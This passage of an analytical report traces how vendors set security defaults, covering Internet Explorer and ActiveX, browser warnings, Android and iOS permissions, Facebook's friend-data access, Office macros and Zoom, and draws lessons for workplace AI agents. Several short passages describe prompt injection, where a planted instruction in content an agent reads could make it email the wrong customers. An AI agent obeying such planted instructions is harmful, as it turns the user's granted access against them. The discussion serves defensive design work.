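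In the terms used for agents, Microsoft fixed its browser's availability at "on" and took the choice away from administrators. The court found that this made it easier for a virus that got in through the browser to infect the rest of the computer. It also exposed people who had chosen Navigator to the risks of ActiveX and left companies without a simple way to stop employees from browsing. Competition from Netscape gave Microsoft the motive, but only the Windows monopoly made the move possible, because computer makers felt they had no real alternative. A company in the same position today would dominate office software and feel threatened by a new agent.

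### Internet Explorer without a serious rival

By most estimates, Internet Explorer accounted for more than 90% of browser use within a year or two of version 6's release in 2001. Microsoft didn't release another major version until 2006. It could have tightened the browser's defaults in 2001 with little fear of losing users, but mostly left them unchanged for the first few years.

The CERT Coordination Center's *Results of the Security in ActiveX Workshop* (2000) describes the settings that Microsoft carried into this period. The workshop's twenty experts, including one from Microsoft, noted that an ActiveX control could do anything the user could do, and that Windows had no mechanism for restricting it. Internet Explorer sorted websites into four zones, each with 106 security settings, and gave any site it didn't recognise medium security. Some settings were all or nothing. For example,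 if a user needed one control that its author hadn't marked as safe for web pages to operate, they had to allow every such control.

The experts knew of very few controls written to do harm. They worried more that attackers would find flaws in legitimate controls and misuse them, since any web page could try to operate a control already on the computer. Prompt injection similarly lets an attacker use the powers of a program the user already trusts. The experts still advised organisations to manage the risk instead of avoiding ActiveX, because the controls were so useful.

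One person complained on Bugtraq, a security mailing list, that Internet Explorer didn't remember when a user refused a control, so the same prompt came back every few seconds. According to the post, people responded by lowering their security settings or accepting controls. This is only one person's account, but Microsoft later changed the prompts to deal with the same problem.

#### The Trustworthy Computing memo

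In 2001 a worm called Code Red infected more than 300,000 computers through Microsoft's web server software, eWeek reported years later. On 15 January 2002, Bill Gates sent all Microsoft employees a memo, which The Register printed in full in *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002). Gates wrote that Microsoft had made its products attractive by adding features and making them easy to extend. Now, he wrote, when staff had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, "we need to choose security". On defaults, he wrote that products should be secure "right out of the box".

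Gates offered Outlook's new protection against email viruses as a good example, but The Register replied that Microsoft had made that simple change only after years of public humiliation.

Gates's reasons were largely commercial. Microsoft was promoting .NET, its new platform for online services, and he warned that people wouldn't use it if they didn't trust it. He mentioned companies that were slow to do business online because existing systems weren't good enough. So even without a serious rival in browsers, Microsoft could lose sales if customers put off buying its next product. It also had real competitors in server software, the kind of product Code Red had attacked. Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) says that when the company extended its new security process beyond Windows, product teams complained that it was too Windows-centric.

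#### What Service Pack 2 changed

The new priority reached most home users in August 2004, when Microsoft released Service Pack 2, a free update to Windows XP. It changed several defaults:

- Windows turned on a firewall that blocked uninvited connections from other computers.
- Windows turned off Messenger, a little-used service for showing messages sent over a network. Andersen and Abella (2004), in *Part 2*, of Microsoft's guide to the update, explain that it gave attackers a way in.
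- Internet Explorer stopped running unsigned ActiveX controls.
- Internet Explorer blocked pop-up windows, as well as downloads that started without a click.
- Web pages stored on the computer itself lost most of their special privileges. Seltzer (2004), in *Locking Down Internet Explorer*, considered this more important than the firewall.

Microsoft also changed how the browser asked for permission. Previously, a malicious site could show repeated installation prompts until the user gave in or clicked the wrong button. *IE in XP SP2 (Part 2)*, a March 2004 post by a Microsoft developer, explains that the browser would now block the control and display a thin bar above the page. The installation prompt appeared only if the user clicked the bar and asked for it, so the control stayed blocked if the user did nothing. Users could also block a publisher permanently.

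These changes disrupted some existing tools and websites. The firewall stopped administrators' tools from reaching other computers until someone opened a port, and some websites had to change how they offered downloads. Andersen and Abella (2004) report in *Part 5* of the guide that Microsoft had planned to apply each new browser restriction everywhere, but customers objected that some restrictions would break their internal applications. Microsoft therefore let administrators set many of them separately for company networks, and left some off there by default.

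Microsoft made all these changes while it still had a near-monopoly. A few readers commented under the developer's post that they had switched to a new browser, Firefox, mostly for its tabs and sometimes for its security, but Firefox was too small at the time to explain an effort that had begun more than two years earlier. The worms and the threat to future sales are better explanations, though these pressures worked slowly. Eight years passed between Internet Exploder and Service Pack 2, and Microsoft took far longer to restrict macros in Office documents.

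### Firefox and Chrome

The non-profit Mozilla, which grew out of Netscape, released Firefox 1.0 in November 2004. Firefox didn't run ActiveX controls, and by 2010 it accounted for between a quarter and a third of browser use. Google launched Chrome in September 2008, and by 2012 it was the most used browser in the world by several counts.

From the start, Google presented the sandbox as one of Chrome's advantages. In older browsers, the code that displayed web pages ran with all of the user's permissions, so an attacker who found a flaw in it could often reach the user's files. Chrome ran this code in separate processes with very few permissions. These processes could open files only through a more trusted part of the browser, which could block the request. An attacker therefore needed a second flaw to escape the sandbox. At first, plug-ins such as Flash ran outside the sandbox, because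 many would otherwise have stopped working.

Google also promoted automatic updates, which installed security fixes in the background. Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* (2013) notes that Chrome and Firefox by then updated themselves and released new versions every six or seven weeks. An automatic update gives the vendor more freedom to act without asking, so it is a permissive default by the definition used for agents. It is also safer for most people than a prompt they keep postponing.

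Neither protection interrupted anybody, and Google could advertise them alongside Chrome's speed, as the economic argument about approval prompts would predict.

### Twenty-five million warnings

Browsers still had to interrupt people sometimes, and the results varied widely. Akhawe and Felt, of the University of California, Berkeley and Google, recorded how people responded to more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox in May and June 2013. The data came from users who had agreed to share it with the browser makers. Each warning filled the page, and the user could either leave or click through to the site.

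| Type of warning | Clicked through in Firefox | Clicked through in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Site may install harmful software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Site may steal passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Browser can't confirm the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The low figures were a surprise because a 2009 laboratory study had found that between 55% and 100% of participants clicked through identity warnings, depending on the browser and the site. A follow-up study found that many participants did so because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task.

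Akhawe and Felt looked for causes of the 37-point gap in the last row. Firefox required three clicks to continue and Chrome only one, but they doubted that this explained much, because 84% of the Firefox users who made the first two clicks also made the third. For warnings about harmful software, Chrome required two clicks and Firefox one, and Chrome's users still clicked through more often. Firefox's warning looked more alarming, with a picture of a policeman and the word "untrusted" in its title, which probably made some difference.

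Part of the gap came from how the browsers handled these warnings. For some important sites, including Google and PayPal, Chrome didn't let users continue. These made up a fifth of its identity warnings, compared with 1% of Firefox's, and the study's rates leave them out. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could account for up to 15 points of the gap. Firefox also remembered exceptions. Suppose somebody leaves one suspicious site and visits another nine times. The same behavior counts as nine click-throughs out of ten warnings in Chrome but one out of two in Firefox, because Firefox doesn't repeat the warning.

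Firefox saved these exceptions permanently unless the user unticked a box. About a fifth of the people who clicked through unticked it, which shows that some were paying attention, but the rest kept the default.

The Firefox figure for identity warnings comes from only about 11,000 warnings shown to people testing early versions, compared with nearly 17 million for Chrome. The difference between the two browsers' figures was still large enough to be worth investigating. *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning* tested six versions of the warning on Chrome users, varying the images, the number of steps and the style. Google later released a redesigned warning that steered people more firmly towards leaving, and the share who left rose from 37% to 62%.

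So a well-designed warning can work, and a vendor can improve a bad one without removing it. But nearly all the warnings about harmful software and stolen passwords were correct, whereas many identity warnings were false alarms caused by badly configured sites. An agent's approval prompts are more like the identity warnings, because most of the actions an agent asks about are harmless. People also see approval prompts far more often than browser warnings, and Akhawe and Felt suspected that repeated warnings had made Chrome's users less attentive.

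### Why competition had different effects

Browser vendors loosened security defaults while competing in the 1990s and tightened them while competing after 2008. In between, a near-monopolist loosened some defaults and tightened others. More competition therefore does not always mean looser defaults, but this history also gives little support for relying on a dominant vendor. At least three conditions had changed by the time Chrome arrived.

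One change was how much harm people could see. In the 1990s the best-known ActiveX attacks were demonstrations. By 2004 many users had experienced worms, pop-ups and unwanted software on their own computers, and a company could win customers by promising to stop them.

Vendors also came to have more to lose from insecure browsers. The court found that computer makers paid nearly all the costs of supporting Windows users, so Microsoft bore little of the trouble its browser caused and stood to gain a great deal from a larger market share. In the two-vendor game, this is a low value of *s*. By 2002, however, Gates believed that insecurity threatened Microsoft's own sales. Google earned most of its money from web advertising, so it presumably had reason to want people to feel safe on the web.

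Switching browsers had also become easier. In the 1990s a browser took a long time to download, and people used fewer than 2% of the free disks that companies sent out in mass mailings. By 2008 a new browser took a few minutes to install over broadband. Workplaces were the exception, because some internal applications needed ActiveX and therefore Internet Explorer.

The three conditions changed together, and computers also became fast enough to run Chrome's many separate processes, so it is hard to say which mattered most. The history shows that competition can favour safer defaults under the right conditions, but it can't show that any one of the three is enough.

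Workplace agents share only some of these conditions. An employee could install Chrome on their own, but an organisation that switches agents has to renegotiate a contract, rebuild connectors and retrain staff. On the other hand, the vendor of an online agent can change its defaults without users installing anything, whereas Microsoft had to persuade millions of people to install an update before its new defaults took effect.

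The comparison is weakest for the sandbox. Most web pages don't need to open the user's files, so Chrome could block that access without making the web much less useful. But an agent that chases late invoices has to read the accounts and send email. A vendor can isolate the computer the agent runs on, as Anthropic does, but if the agent may email customers, a planted instruction can still make it email the wrong ones.

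## App stores and app permissions

Smartphone apps resemble agents more closely than web pages do, because many apps need private data to work, such as the user's location for a map or contacts for a messaging app. Phone platforms therefore had to decide who would check an app before it was installed and when to ask the user for permission. Apple and Google made different choices in 2008 and competed for years under those different approaches.

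### Two ways to let an app in

Apple opened its App Store in July 2008. A developer paid $99 a year and submitted each app to Apple, whose staff checked it against the company's rules before anyone could download it. Once installed, the app could open only its own files. When it first requested the user's location, the phone displayed a prompt, and the user could refuse and still keep the app.

At first, though, Apple asked users for permission for very little besides location. *Smartphones and Privacy Expectations* (King, 2012) noted that developers could copy contact lists, photos and other data from both Apple's and Google's phones, and that the contracts limiting what they did with this data protected users only if they were enforced. In February 2012 a programmer discovered that Path, a social network that had passed Apple's review, was uploading its users' entire address books. That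 September, Apple began asking users before letting apps access their contacts.

Google opened its store, Android Market, in October 2008 and charged developers $25 once. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, describe how an app reached a phone:

1. The developer listed the permissions the app needed in a file packaged with it. Android 2.2 had 134 to choose from.
2. The developer published the app, and Google did not review it.
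3. A user who pressed "Download" saw a final page with the list of permissions, under headings such as "Your messages".
4. The user accepted the whole list or cancelled the installation. Android didn't raise the matter again.

Each company's approach to app review suited its business. Apple sold phones, and its review gave buyers a reason to trust developers they had never heard of. It also gave Apple power over competitors such as Google, whose telephone app, Google Voice, waited more than a year for approval. Google gave Android away to phone makers, earned its money from advertising and had started later than Apple, so it needed apps quickly. If a security review deters developers as a fee would, as Rochet and Tirole's model suggests, Google's light review did little to deter them. By July 2011 its store had more than 250,000 apps and six billion downloads. Cheap phones from many manufacturers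 also contributed to this growth, so these figures don't measure how much the light review helped. Felt and colleagues report that malicious apps were arriving at a growing rate.

This fits the prediction that challengers have looser defaults than leaders, but only for the early years. Google kept the same design long after Android phones began outselling the iPhone.

### Who read the list

With no app review, users were the main safeguard, and that only worked if they read the list of permissions. Felt and colleagues tested whether they did in two studies in the autumn of 2011. In September they surveyed 308 Android users in the United States and Canada, recruited through advertisements inside apps. In October they met 25 people from the San Francisco area in a coffee shop and asked them to install a coupon app on their own phones while thinking aloud. The researchers introduced themselves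 as computer science students and didn't mention security, so that participants wouldn't be unusually careful.

In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. In the coffee shop, 4 of the 24 people counted (17%) looked at them. Ten more knew the list existed but didn't look, and the other ten had never noticed it. Both samples are small, but two very different methods gave nearly the same figure, which is reassuring.

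The survey also included three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allowed. Only 8 of 302 people (3%) answered all three correctly. An answer counted as correct only if the person ticked every correct option and no wrong ones, but 53% of answers contained at least one correct option. Google's wording caused some of the confusion. The permission to place phone calls appeared under the large heading "Services that cost you money", and 27 people thought it let the app charge their credit card, almost as many as the 30 who knew it could make calls.

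Of the ten participants who knew about the permission list but didn't look at it, three said they used to. Android showed a warning for about 90% of apps, and one participant had stopped worrying about location access because so many apps requested it.

A fifth of the 25 interviewees could describe a time when permissions had made them cancel an installation, and six had learned about permissions from app reviews. Felt and colleagues suggested that users who pay attention to permissions could protect the rest by writing reviews. In an organisation, a competent administrator can check permissions for everyone.

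### Permission at the moment of use

In Android 6.0, released in October 2015, Google replaced the list of permissions shown at installation with prompts that appeared when an app first tried to use something sensitive, such as the camera. The user's answer applied to later requests of the same kind from that app. Users could refuse one permission and still use the app. Android now granted permissions that Google considered less risky, including internet access, without a prompt.

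There was good evidence that people wanted more say over app permissions. In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) gave 36 people phones that recorded every use of a permission, then asked them about some of those uses. At least 80% would have blocked at least one request, and the group as a whole considered more than a third of the requests invasive.

Asking once solved only part of this. Someone who lets an app read their location while they are looking at a map may not want it to do so overnight, but the first answer covers both. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017), a follow-up with 131 people, compared several rules with what users said they wanted at the time. A program that learned each person's preferences and accounted for the circumstances matched their decisions 96.8% of the time and made about a quarter as many errors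 as asking on first use. This is encouraging for automated review of agents, although predicting what a user would prefer is easier than catching an attacker trying to fool the reviewer.

The new default spread slowly. As of November 2016, only 24.3% of Android users had it. Developers could also keep the old list by not updating their apps for version 6, and Google allowed new apps to use the old list until August 2018. Later versions of Android limited permissions further. Since 2020, users have been able to grant some permissions for one time only, and Android withdraws permissions from apps they haven't opened for months.

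It isn't clear how much competition had to do with the change. By 2015 Android ran on roughly four in five new smartphones, so Google was not short of users. It may have been responding to Apple, which had begun to advertise privacy as a reason to buy an iPhone, or to its own years of trouble with malicious apps.

### Facebook and its users' friends

Facebook kept a much looser default for its developers, and most of the people it affected had never chosen the apps. It opened its platform to outside developers in 2007. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, later brought an antitrust case against the company and lost at trial in 2025. In its complaint, the FTC described open access as a way to attract developers and users, and so sell more advertising.

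The Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) describes how, from 2010, when somebody installed an app such as a quiz, Facebook could send the developer data about that person and all of their friends, including birthdays, photos and work histories. The friends saw no request. They could opt out only on a settings page about apps, which people who didn't use apps had no reason to open, and very few opted out.

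Facebook settled, so no court tested these allegations, but many of them quote its own documents. In a September 2013 audit, Facebook found that one app had made more than 450 million requests for data in 30 days, about 33 for each of its monthly users. One employee was surprised that "we are giving out a lot here for no obvious reason". Managers had already decided to end access to friends' data, but they also considered treating developers differently based on how much they spent on mobile advertising with Facebook. Facebook would ask those who spent more than $250,000 to confirm that they needed the data, and those who spent less would lose it.

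Facebook announced the change to developers in April 2014, along with a promise to keep its core products stable for two years (Spehar, 2014, *The New Facebook Login and Graph API 2.0*). Existing apps kept their access for another year. Facebook also began to review which permissions an app could request, and let users decline individual ones.

These stricter rules seem to have been good for business. *What to Expect on April 30* (Cross, 2015) reported that Facebook had reviewed more than 40,000 apps, that apps using the new login asked for half as many permissions on average, and that the share of people who completed the login rose by 11 percentage points. The figures are Facebook's own, and it redesigned the login screen at the same time. But they suggest that the old default scared off some users and that developers had asked for data they didn't need. People approved the most common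 requests more than 97% of the time even when they could refuse.

#### Cambridge Analytica

According to the FTC, the extra year for existing apps let Aleksandr Kogan, a developer working with the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, keep access to friends' data by repurposing an app he already had on Facebook. The app turned Facebook profiles into personality scores, which Cambridge Analytica matched with US voter records. An FTC opinion puts the app's users at 250,000 to 270,000 and the friends whose data it collected at 50 to 65 million, or roughly 200 friends per user. MediaPost's *Cambridge Analytica Duped Facebook Users, FTC Finds* reports that Facebook's own estimate was higher, at up to 87 million.

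Facebook's customers and investors couldn't react to any of this until they heard about it. The SEC (2019), which regulates American securities markets, alleged that Facebook knew by December 2015 that Kogan had sold the data, but described such misuse to investors as hypothetical until March 2018. The Department of Justice says that more than two dozen favoured developers kept access to friends' data after the 2015 deadline, some until June 2018.

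In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its revenue the previous year. The FTC (2019) called it the largest penalty ever imposed on a company for violating consumers' privacy. The settlement requires Facebook to cut off developers who can't justify their need for specific data. The company had been under an FTC order about the same practice since 2012, so the threat of a penalty alone had not prevented the violations.

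### App Tracking Transparency

In April 2021 Apple tightened a default that mainly affected other companies. Every iPhone has an advertising identifier, which lets companies recognise the same phone in different apps. Previously, apps could read it unless the user found the setting that blocked this. Under Apple's new policy, App Tracking Transparency, an app can read the identifier only if the user agrees to a prompt mostly written by Apple.

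Estimates of how many people agree to tracking vary widely. PPC Land's *Apple faces four month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany* (2026) cites rates of 11% to 15% soon after launch, and an industry average of 38% in early 2026, up from 35% a year earlier. *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig et al., 2022) cites another early estimate of at least 41%. The rate depends on which apps analysts include and whether they count all users or only those who saw the prompt. All these rates are far below Facebook's 97%. Someone who refused to share an email address risked trouble with an app they wanted to use, whereas Apple does not let apps withhold features from people who refuse tracking.

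Kollnig and colleagues also compared 1,759 apps before and after the policy. Apple stopped apps from collecting the identifier without consent, but the apps contained about as much tracking code as before. Some had begun to identify phones by their other characteristics, which breaks Apple's rules.

#### Who paid for it

Facebook's parent company, Meta, told investors in February 2022 that Apple's change would cost it about $10 billion in revenue that year. Smaller companies had fewer ways to adapt. France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, found in *Targeted advertising* that the policy was particularly harmful to small publishers, which depend on data from other companies because they have little of their own.

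Apple had commercial reasons to be strict. It often takes a commission when users pay for an app but generally gets no share of an app's advertising revenue, so it could gain if developers switched from advertising to charging, though few did. A four-year study by Reinhold Kesler, reported by PPC Land, found that the policy raised the likelihood of an app charging an upfront price by only 0.071 percentage points. Apple also sells advertising based on data from its own services, and it exempted that business from the prompt.

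Competition authorities objected to this unequal treatment more than to the strictness:

- **France** fined Apple €150 million in March 2025. Publishers had to ask users twice, once to comply with privacy law and once for Apple, while Apple asked once for its own advertising and before late 2021 hadn't asked at all. Apple appealed, and *Apple fined €150M over App Tracking Transparency* lists the case as undecided in April 2026.
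- **Italy** fined it €98.6 million in December 2025. The Italian Competition Authority (2025) held that Apple could have protected users equally well with a single request. Ferrari and Hirst (2025), in *Apple fined €98m in Italy for abusive app-tracking rules*, report a further finding that the design raised competitors' advertising costs.
- **Germany** closed its case in August 2026 without a fine, after Apple agreed to redesign the prompt. Apple will remove a warning hand and the word "tracking", and publishers will get up to 4,000 characters to make their case.
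- **Poland** ordered similar changes in October 2026, according to Warsaw Business Journal's *UOKiK intervenes in Apple’s App Tracking Transparency policy* (2026).

The German authority compared the two prompts in detail. Tsai (2026), in *App Tracking Transparency Changes in Germany*, quotes the writer Nick Heer, who found it most damning that the button to refuse was at the top when another company asked for data and at the bottom when Apple did.

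Reuter (2026), in *Kartellamt verpflichtet Apple zu manipulativem Design*, argues that the German authority's remedy has weakened a warning that protected users well, in a case that newspaper publishers had pushed for. When the authority announced the outcome, its president, Andreas Mundt, said that Apple may protect users more than the law requires, as long as it treats its own services no better than its competitors'. Apple could also have met that condition by putting the same stern prompt on its own advertising. The French privacy regulator thought that small changes to the prompt would have removed the double request and kept the protection.

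### What carries over to agents

An administrator who connects an agent to the company's email approves a list of permissions before anyone has used them, much as an Android user did in 2011. The administrator probably reads the list more carefully but has a harder judgement to make, because an app does what its developer programmed, while an agent's next action depends on what it has just read, including any planted instructions. Asking for permission on first use wouldn't solve this. Android has since added one-time permissions and automatic withdrawal of permissions after months without use. Both would suit connectors well, since Wang and colleagues found that agents' permissions only widen.

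When a team adds an agent to a chat channel, the agent can read messages from colleagues and customers who had no part in the decision, much as Facebook apps could collect data about users' friends. A platform that wants more agents has little reason to ask all these people for permission, and Facebook's record suggests that the platform may be slowest to restrict the developers who bring in the most money. When it does restrict them, customers should ask who else benefits. Slack's limits on outside apps' access to messages, for example, could protect its customers and also hold back agents that compete with its own.

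Agent vendors would find it harder to sell safety the way Apple sold privacy. Apple's users only had to tap once per app, and advertisers and publishers bore most of the cost, whereas an agent's approval prompts take up the time of the vendor's own customers every day. Vendors that own a platform and also sell an agent are best placed to follow Apple, because they can impose strict prompts on competitors' agents and advertise this as safety. A buyer can check for this by comparing the platform's defaults for its own agent with its defaults for competitors' agents.

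## Macros in Microsoft Office and meeting security at Zoom

Microsoft Office and Zoom are closer to workplace agents than browsers or phone apps are, because organisations used both for work, administrators could change the settings, and the dispute in each case was over a default. Microsoft took more than twenty years to tighten its default for macros, while Zoom tightened its default for meetings within weeks of a scandal.

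### What a macro can do

A macro is a small program stored inside a document, usually written in Microsoft's language Visual Basic for Applications (VBA). An accountant might use one to turn a month of transactions into a formatted report. But Microsoft warns that malicious code in a macro can access the identity, files and network of whoever enabled it. An attacker who emails a fake invoice to one employee can therefore get into the company's network, steal data or install ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. Attackers have misused macros since the 1990s, and The Stack's *Microsoft backtracks on change to block Office macros, despite security concerns* gives the Melissa virus of 1999 as an example.

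For years, Office opened such a document with its macros switched off and showed a warning bar with a button to enable them. Check Point Research's *The Death of “Please Enable Macros” and What it Means* (2022) points out that macros were already "blocked by default", but a single click unblocked them. The attacker wrote the page below this approval prompt, and often used it to tell readers that they had to enable macros to see the contents. Office also remembered the click, so the macros in that file could run every time the user opened it.

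By March 2016, Microsoft knew that the warning often failed. It reported that 98% of the Office-targeted threats detected by its email security service used macros, although it didn't say how many of these attacks succeeded. Microsoft added an option to Office 2016 that let administrators block macros in files from the internet and gave users no button to override the block. Microsoft said customers' main request was for the same option in Office 2013.

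However, the option was off by default. Sophos' *Office macro security* notes that turning it on was not straightforward for small businesses and home users. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* says that the "business" edition of its Office apps, unlike the "enterprise" edition, doesn't support such policies. So for six years a company with a good security team could use the stricter setting, while most others relied on employees not clicking the button.

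It is hard to say how much damage this did. IT Brew's *After some block and forth, Microsoft stops Office macros by default* (2022) reports that the security company Expel found that 82% of incidents leading up to ransomware in early 2022 began with macro-enabled Word documents or zipped JavaScript files. Kevin Beaumont, a former Microsoft security researcher, attributed about a quarter of ransomware entry to macros. Expel's figure is higher partly because it also counts JavaScript files.

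### Microsoft's reversal in 2022

Microsoft's new default relies on Mark of the Web, a label Windows attaches to files from the internet. If a file has this label, Office blocks its macros and shows a bar with a "Learn More" button but no button to enable them. To run the macros, a user must open the file's properties and tick a box marked "Unblock". Administrators can exempt particular folders or trusted publishers who sign their macros. Users can usually still allow macros, but no longer with one click inside an attacker's document.

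The change took two attempts:

| Date in 2022 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 February | Microsoft announces the new default for five Office apps on Windows |
| 12 April | Customers testing preview versions begin to receive it |
| 6 June | It reaches the standard update channel |
| 6 July | A Microsoft employee confirms that the company is withdrawing it |
| 20 July | Microsoft says it will resume |
| 27 July | The standard channel begins to receive it again |

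Microsoft began the rollback without telling customers. One customer, Vince Hardwick, noticed when he tried to reproduce the new warning and it no longer appeared. A Microsoft employee replied that the rollback was "based on feedback received" (The Hacker News, 2022). Hardwick was annoyed because his company had just paid for a digital certificate to keep its macros working. Another commenter was relieved, and told Microsoft that small and mid-sized businesses didn't have the staff to manage the new default. Those businesses were also the most exposed under the old one.

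Security experts criticised the rollback. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called it a terrible idea and said she had lost count of the campaigns that had used macros to target civil society groups.

Microsoft had called the rollback temporary, and it lasted about three weeks. When the block returned, the main improvement was to the instructions. Office Watch's *Inside the Office VBA/Mark of the Web changes* counted about a thousand new words, mostly a table explaining how to get around the block for documents users wanted to open. This suggests that many customers had objected because they didn't know how to keep legitimate macros running. Others continued to object. One person whose company produces Excel reports wrote that clients complained about the block every day. Microsoft kept the block anyway and extended it to its slowest update channel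 in January 2023.

Microsoft cited ransomware and the growth of remote work when it announced the change, but it had recommended the stricter setting to administrators for years. TechTarget's *Microsoft disables VBA macros by default* reported that the reason for the timing was unclear, and Microsoft declined to comment. The change came two decades after Gates promised in his memo that products would be secure from the start.

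### What attackers did next

Attackers' use of macro-enabled attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022, according to *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* by Proofpoint, a company that filters email for malware. Over the same months, the number of campaigns using Windows shortcuts and container files (files that hold other files) rose by nearly 175%.

Attackers used container files to avoid the new block. When someone downloads a container from the internet, Windows labels it but may not label the spreadsheet inside. Without that label, Office treats the spreadsheet as a local file and offers the old button to enable its macros. An attacker can also avoid macros by putting an ordinary malicious program in the container.

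The 66% figure has several weaknesses. It comes from campaigns that Proofpoint's own researchers had analysed, and the numbers are small. Computer Weekly reports just under 70 campaigns with VBA macros in October 2021 and just over 21 in June 2022. One large criminal group could change the trend, as one did in March 2022 by sending a burst of malicious Excel files. The period ended only weeks after the block first reached the standard channel, so most of the fall came before the block could have stopped many attacks, perhaps because attackers were preparing for it. Microsoft had also announced in October 2021 that it would block an older type of Excel macro.

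In a later report, Proofpoint found that attackers were still trying one file type after another and that no single method had replaced macros. ITPro's *Malicious URLs overtake email attachments as the biggest malware threat* reports a more recent Proofpoint finding that email attacks used malicious links four times as often as attachments. The new default probably made attackers' work harder, but these findings cover only the methods attackers used, so we can't tell from them whether fewer companies suffered an attack.

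### How Zoom won its customers

Eric Yuan, vice president of engineering at Cisco's video meeting service Webex, left to found Zoom in 2011. Zoom entered a crowded market. It overtook its rivals mainly because it was easy to use, according to Lev-Ram (2020) in *Everyone is using Zoom, but is that what Zoom wants?* Older products typically required several clicks and downloads before video started. Zoom let guests join from a link without an account, and meetings needed no password by default.

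In 2018 Apple's Safari browser began asking people to confirm before a link opened another app. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Zoom Video Communications, Inc*, Zoom responded that July by secretly installing a small web server on customers' Macs to bypass the prompt, saving users a click. Anyone who clicked a meeting link, or visited a web page with a meeting embedded, could then join automatically with their camera on, unless they had changed the default video setting. The server remained after a user deleted Zoom and could reinstall the app by itself.

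The FTC's *Zoom Video Communications, Inc.; Analysis to Aid Public Comment* (2020) puts the number of affected Macs at 3.8 million. In July 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, filed its *Complaint, Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019), which asked the FTC to investigate. Apple removed the server that month through an automatic update, restoring the approval prompt that Zoom, a newcomer in a competitive market, had removed from Apple's platform.

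Zoom also advertised its security, claiming from at least 2016 to offer end-to-end encryption, which means that only the people in a meeting can decode it. In a 2017 blog post, it called its encryption important to businesses and one reason for the company's growth. But Zoom's servers held the keys for nearly all meetings, so the company could have decoded them. Customers could easily see how quickly a meeting started but not who held the keys, which is the problem Anderson described. Yuan wrote in April 2020 that thousands of enterprises had done exhaustive security reviews before choosing Zoom, but those reviews didn't lead the company to correct its claim.

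### New defaults in April 2020

Zoom had about 10 million daily meeting participants in December 2019 and more than 200 million by March 2020, when much of the world was in lockdown. Strangers began intruding on meetings, often with offensive material, a practice that became known as Zoombombing. Reuters (2020) reported that SpaceX had banned employees from using the app.

Yuan apologised and said Zoom had designed its product mainly for large institutions with their own IT departments. But the FTC says about 88% of Zoom's 600,000 paying customers in July 2019 were small businesses with ten or fewer employees. Large customers may have provided more of the revenue, but many small firms without IT staff were already using Zoom's defaults before the pandemic.

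Zoom emailed its customers on 3 April to announce two changes that would start two days later. Crépin-Leblond (2020), in *Zoom Meetings Security Enhancements*, forwarded the full message to a mailing list:

- **Passwords** would be on, even for meetings that people had already scheduled. Guests who joined through a link would notice no difference, because the link included the password.
- **Waiting rooms** would be on by default, so guests would have to wait until the host admitted them.

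The password could stop someone who had guessed a meeting's number but not someone who had found its link on social media. The waiting room could stop both, though it made more work for the host.

By 15 April, free users, paying customers with a single licence and schools in Zoom's education programme had the new defaults, according to a Zoom progress report forwarded by Alfredo Calderón. The report doesn't mention larger business accounts, where an administrator could choose. Zoom thus gave the stricter defaults to the customers least likely to have an administrator, whereas Microsoft's 2016 option had mainly helped customers who had one.

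#### Did growth suffer?

Yuan expected the changes to make Zoom somewhat harder to use, but he told Lev-Ram that "we have to win back trust." He also paused work on new features so his engineers could fix security problems. In a television interview quoted by eWeek, he said Zoom should have enforced passwords and waiting rooms earlier.

There is no sign that Zoom's growth suffered. It reached 300 million daily participants in April. In November, FTC commissioner Rohit Chopra noted that Zoom had nearly four times as many customers with 10 or more employees as a year earlier. Good Morning America reported that Zoom's share price had risen more than 400% since January.

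This is weak evidence that strict defaults don't drive customers away, because the pandemic increased demand so much that it could have hidden a large loss of customers to rivals. Webex, which was advertising its privacy and security, more than tripled its monthly meeting minutes in the United States in March. Zoom had also set up its passwords so that most guests never had to type one, and it would probably have lost more users if it had made everyone do so.

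### The FTC settlement

In November 2020 Zoom agreed to settle the FTC's allegations about its encryption claims and the hidden web server. The FTC also alleged that Zoom left some recorded meetings unencrypted on its servers for up to 60 days, despite telling customers it stored them securely once a meeting ended.

The settlement, which Christine Wilson (2021), in *Statement of Commissioner Christine S. Wilson*, says the FTC made final on 1 February 2021, requires Zoom to:

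- run a comprehensive security programme
- check software updates for security flaws and make sure they don't interfere with other companies' protections
- stop misrepresenting its privacy and security practices
- have an independent assessor examine its security programme every two years for twenty years.

Under the settlement, Zoom paid no money and did not admit wrongdoing, though the FTC said each later violation could cost it up to $43,280. The commissioners approved the settlement three to two. Chopra voted against it, arguing that deception had helped Zoom take customers from honest competitors and that the settlement did nothing for those customers or competitors. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, the other dissenter, thought it failed to address Zoom's tendency to put ease of use ahead of privacy.

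The FTC's charges didn't include Zoombombing, and Zoom had changed its defaults seven months before the settlement. Bad publicity and the risk of losing customers had worked much faster than the regulator. But the publicity was about problems that people could see, and dealing with the rest took outside researchers and an investigation.

### Why Microsoft took so much longer

Many businesses relied on macros for their daily work, so a stricter default stopped some of their documents from working. Their complaints led Microsoft to withdraw the default for three weeks. Few of Zoom's customers depended on meetings having no password, and those who sent links hardly had to change anything.

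Zoom was also easier to blame, because everyone in a meeting could see an intruder. A macro attack usually began with an employee clicking a button, which made it easier to blame the employee than the default. The two cases suggest that vendors take longer to fix a loose setting when customers depend on it, and fix it sooner after a public failure. The evidence for the effect of public failure comes mostly from Zoom, since no single incident clearly explains Microsoft's decision.

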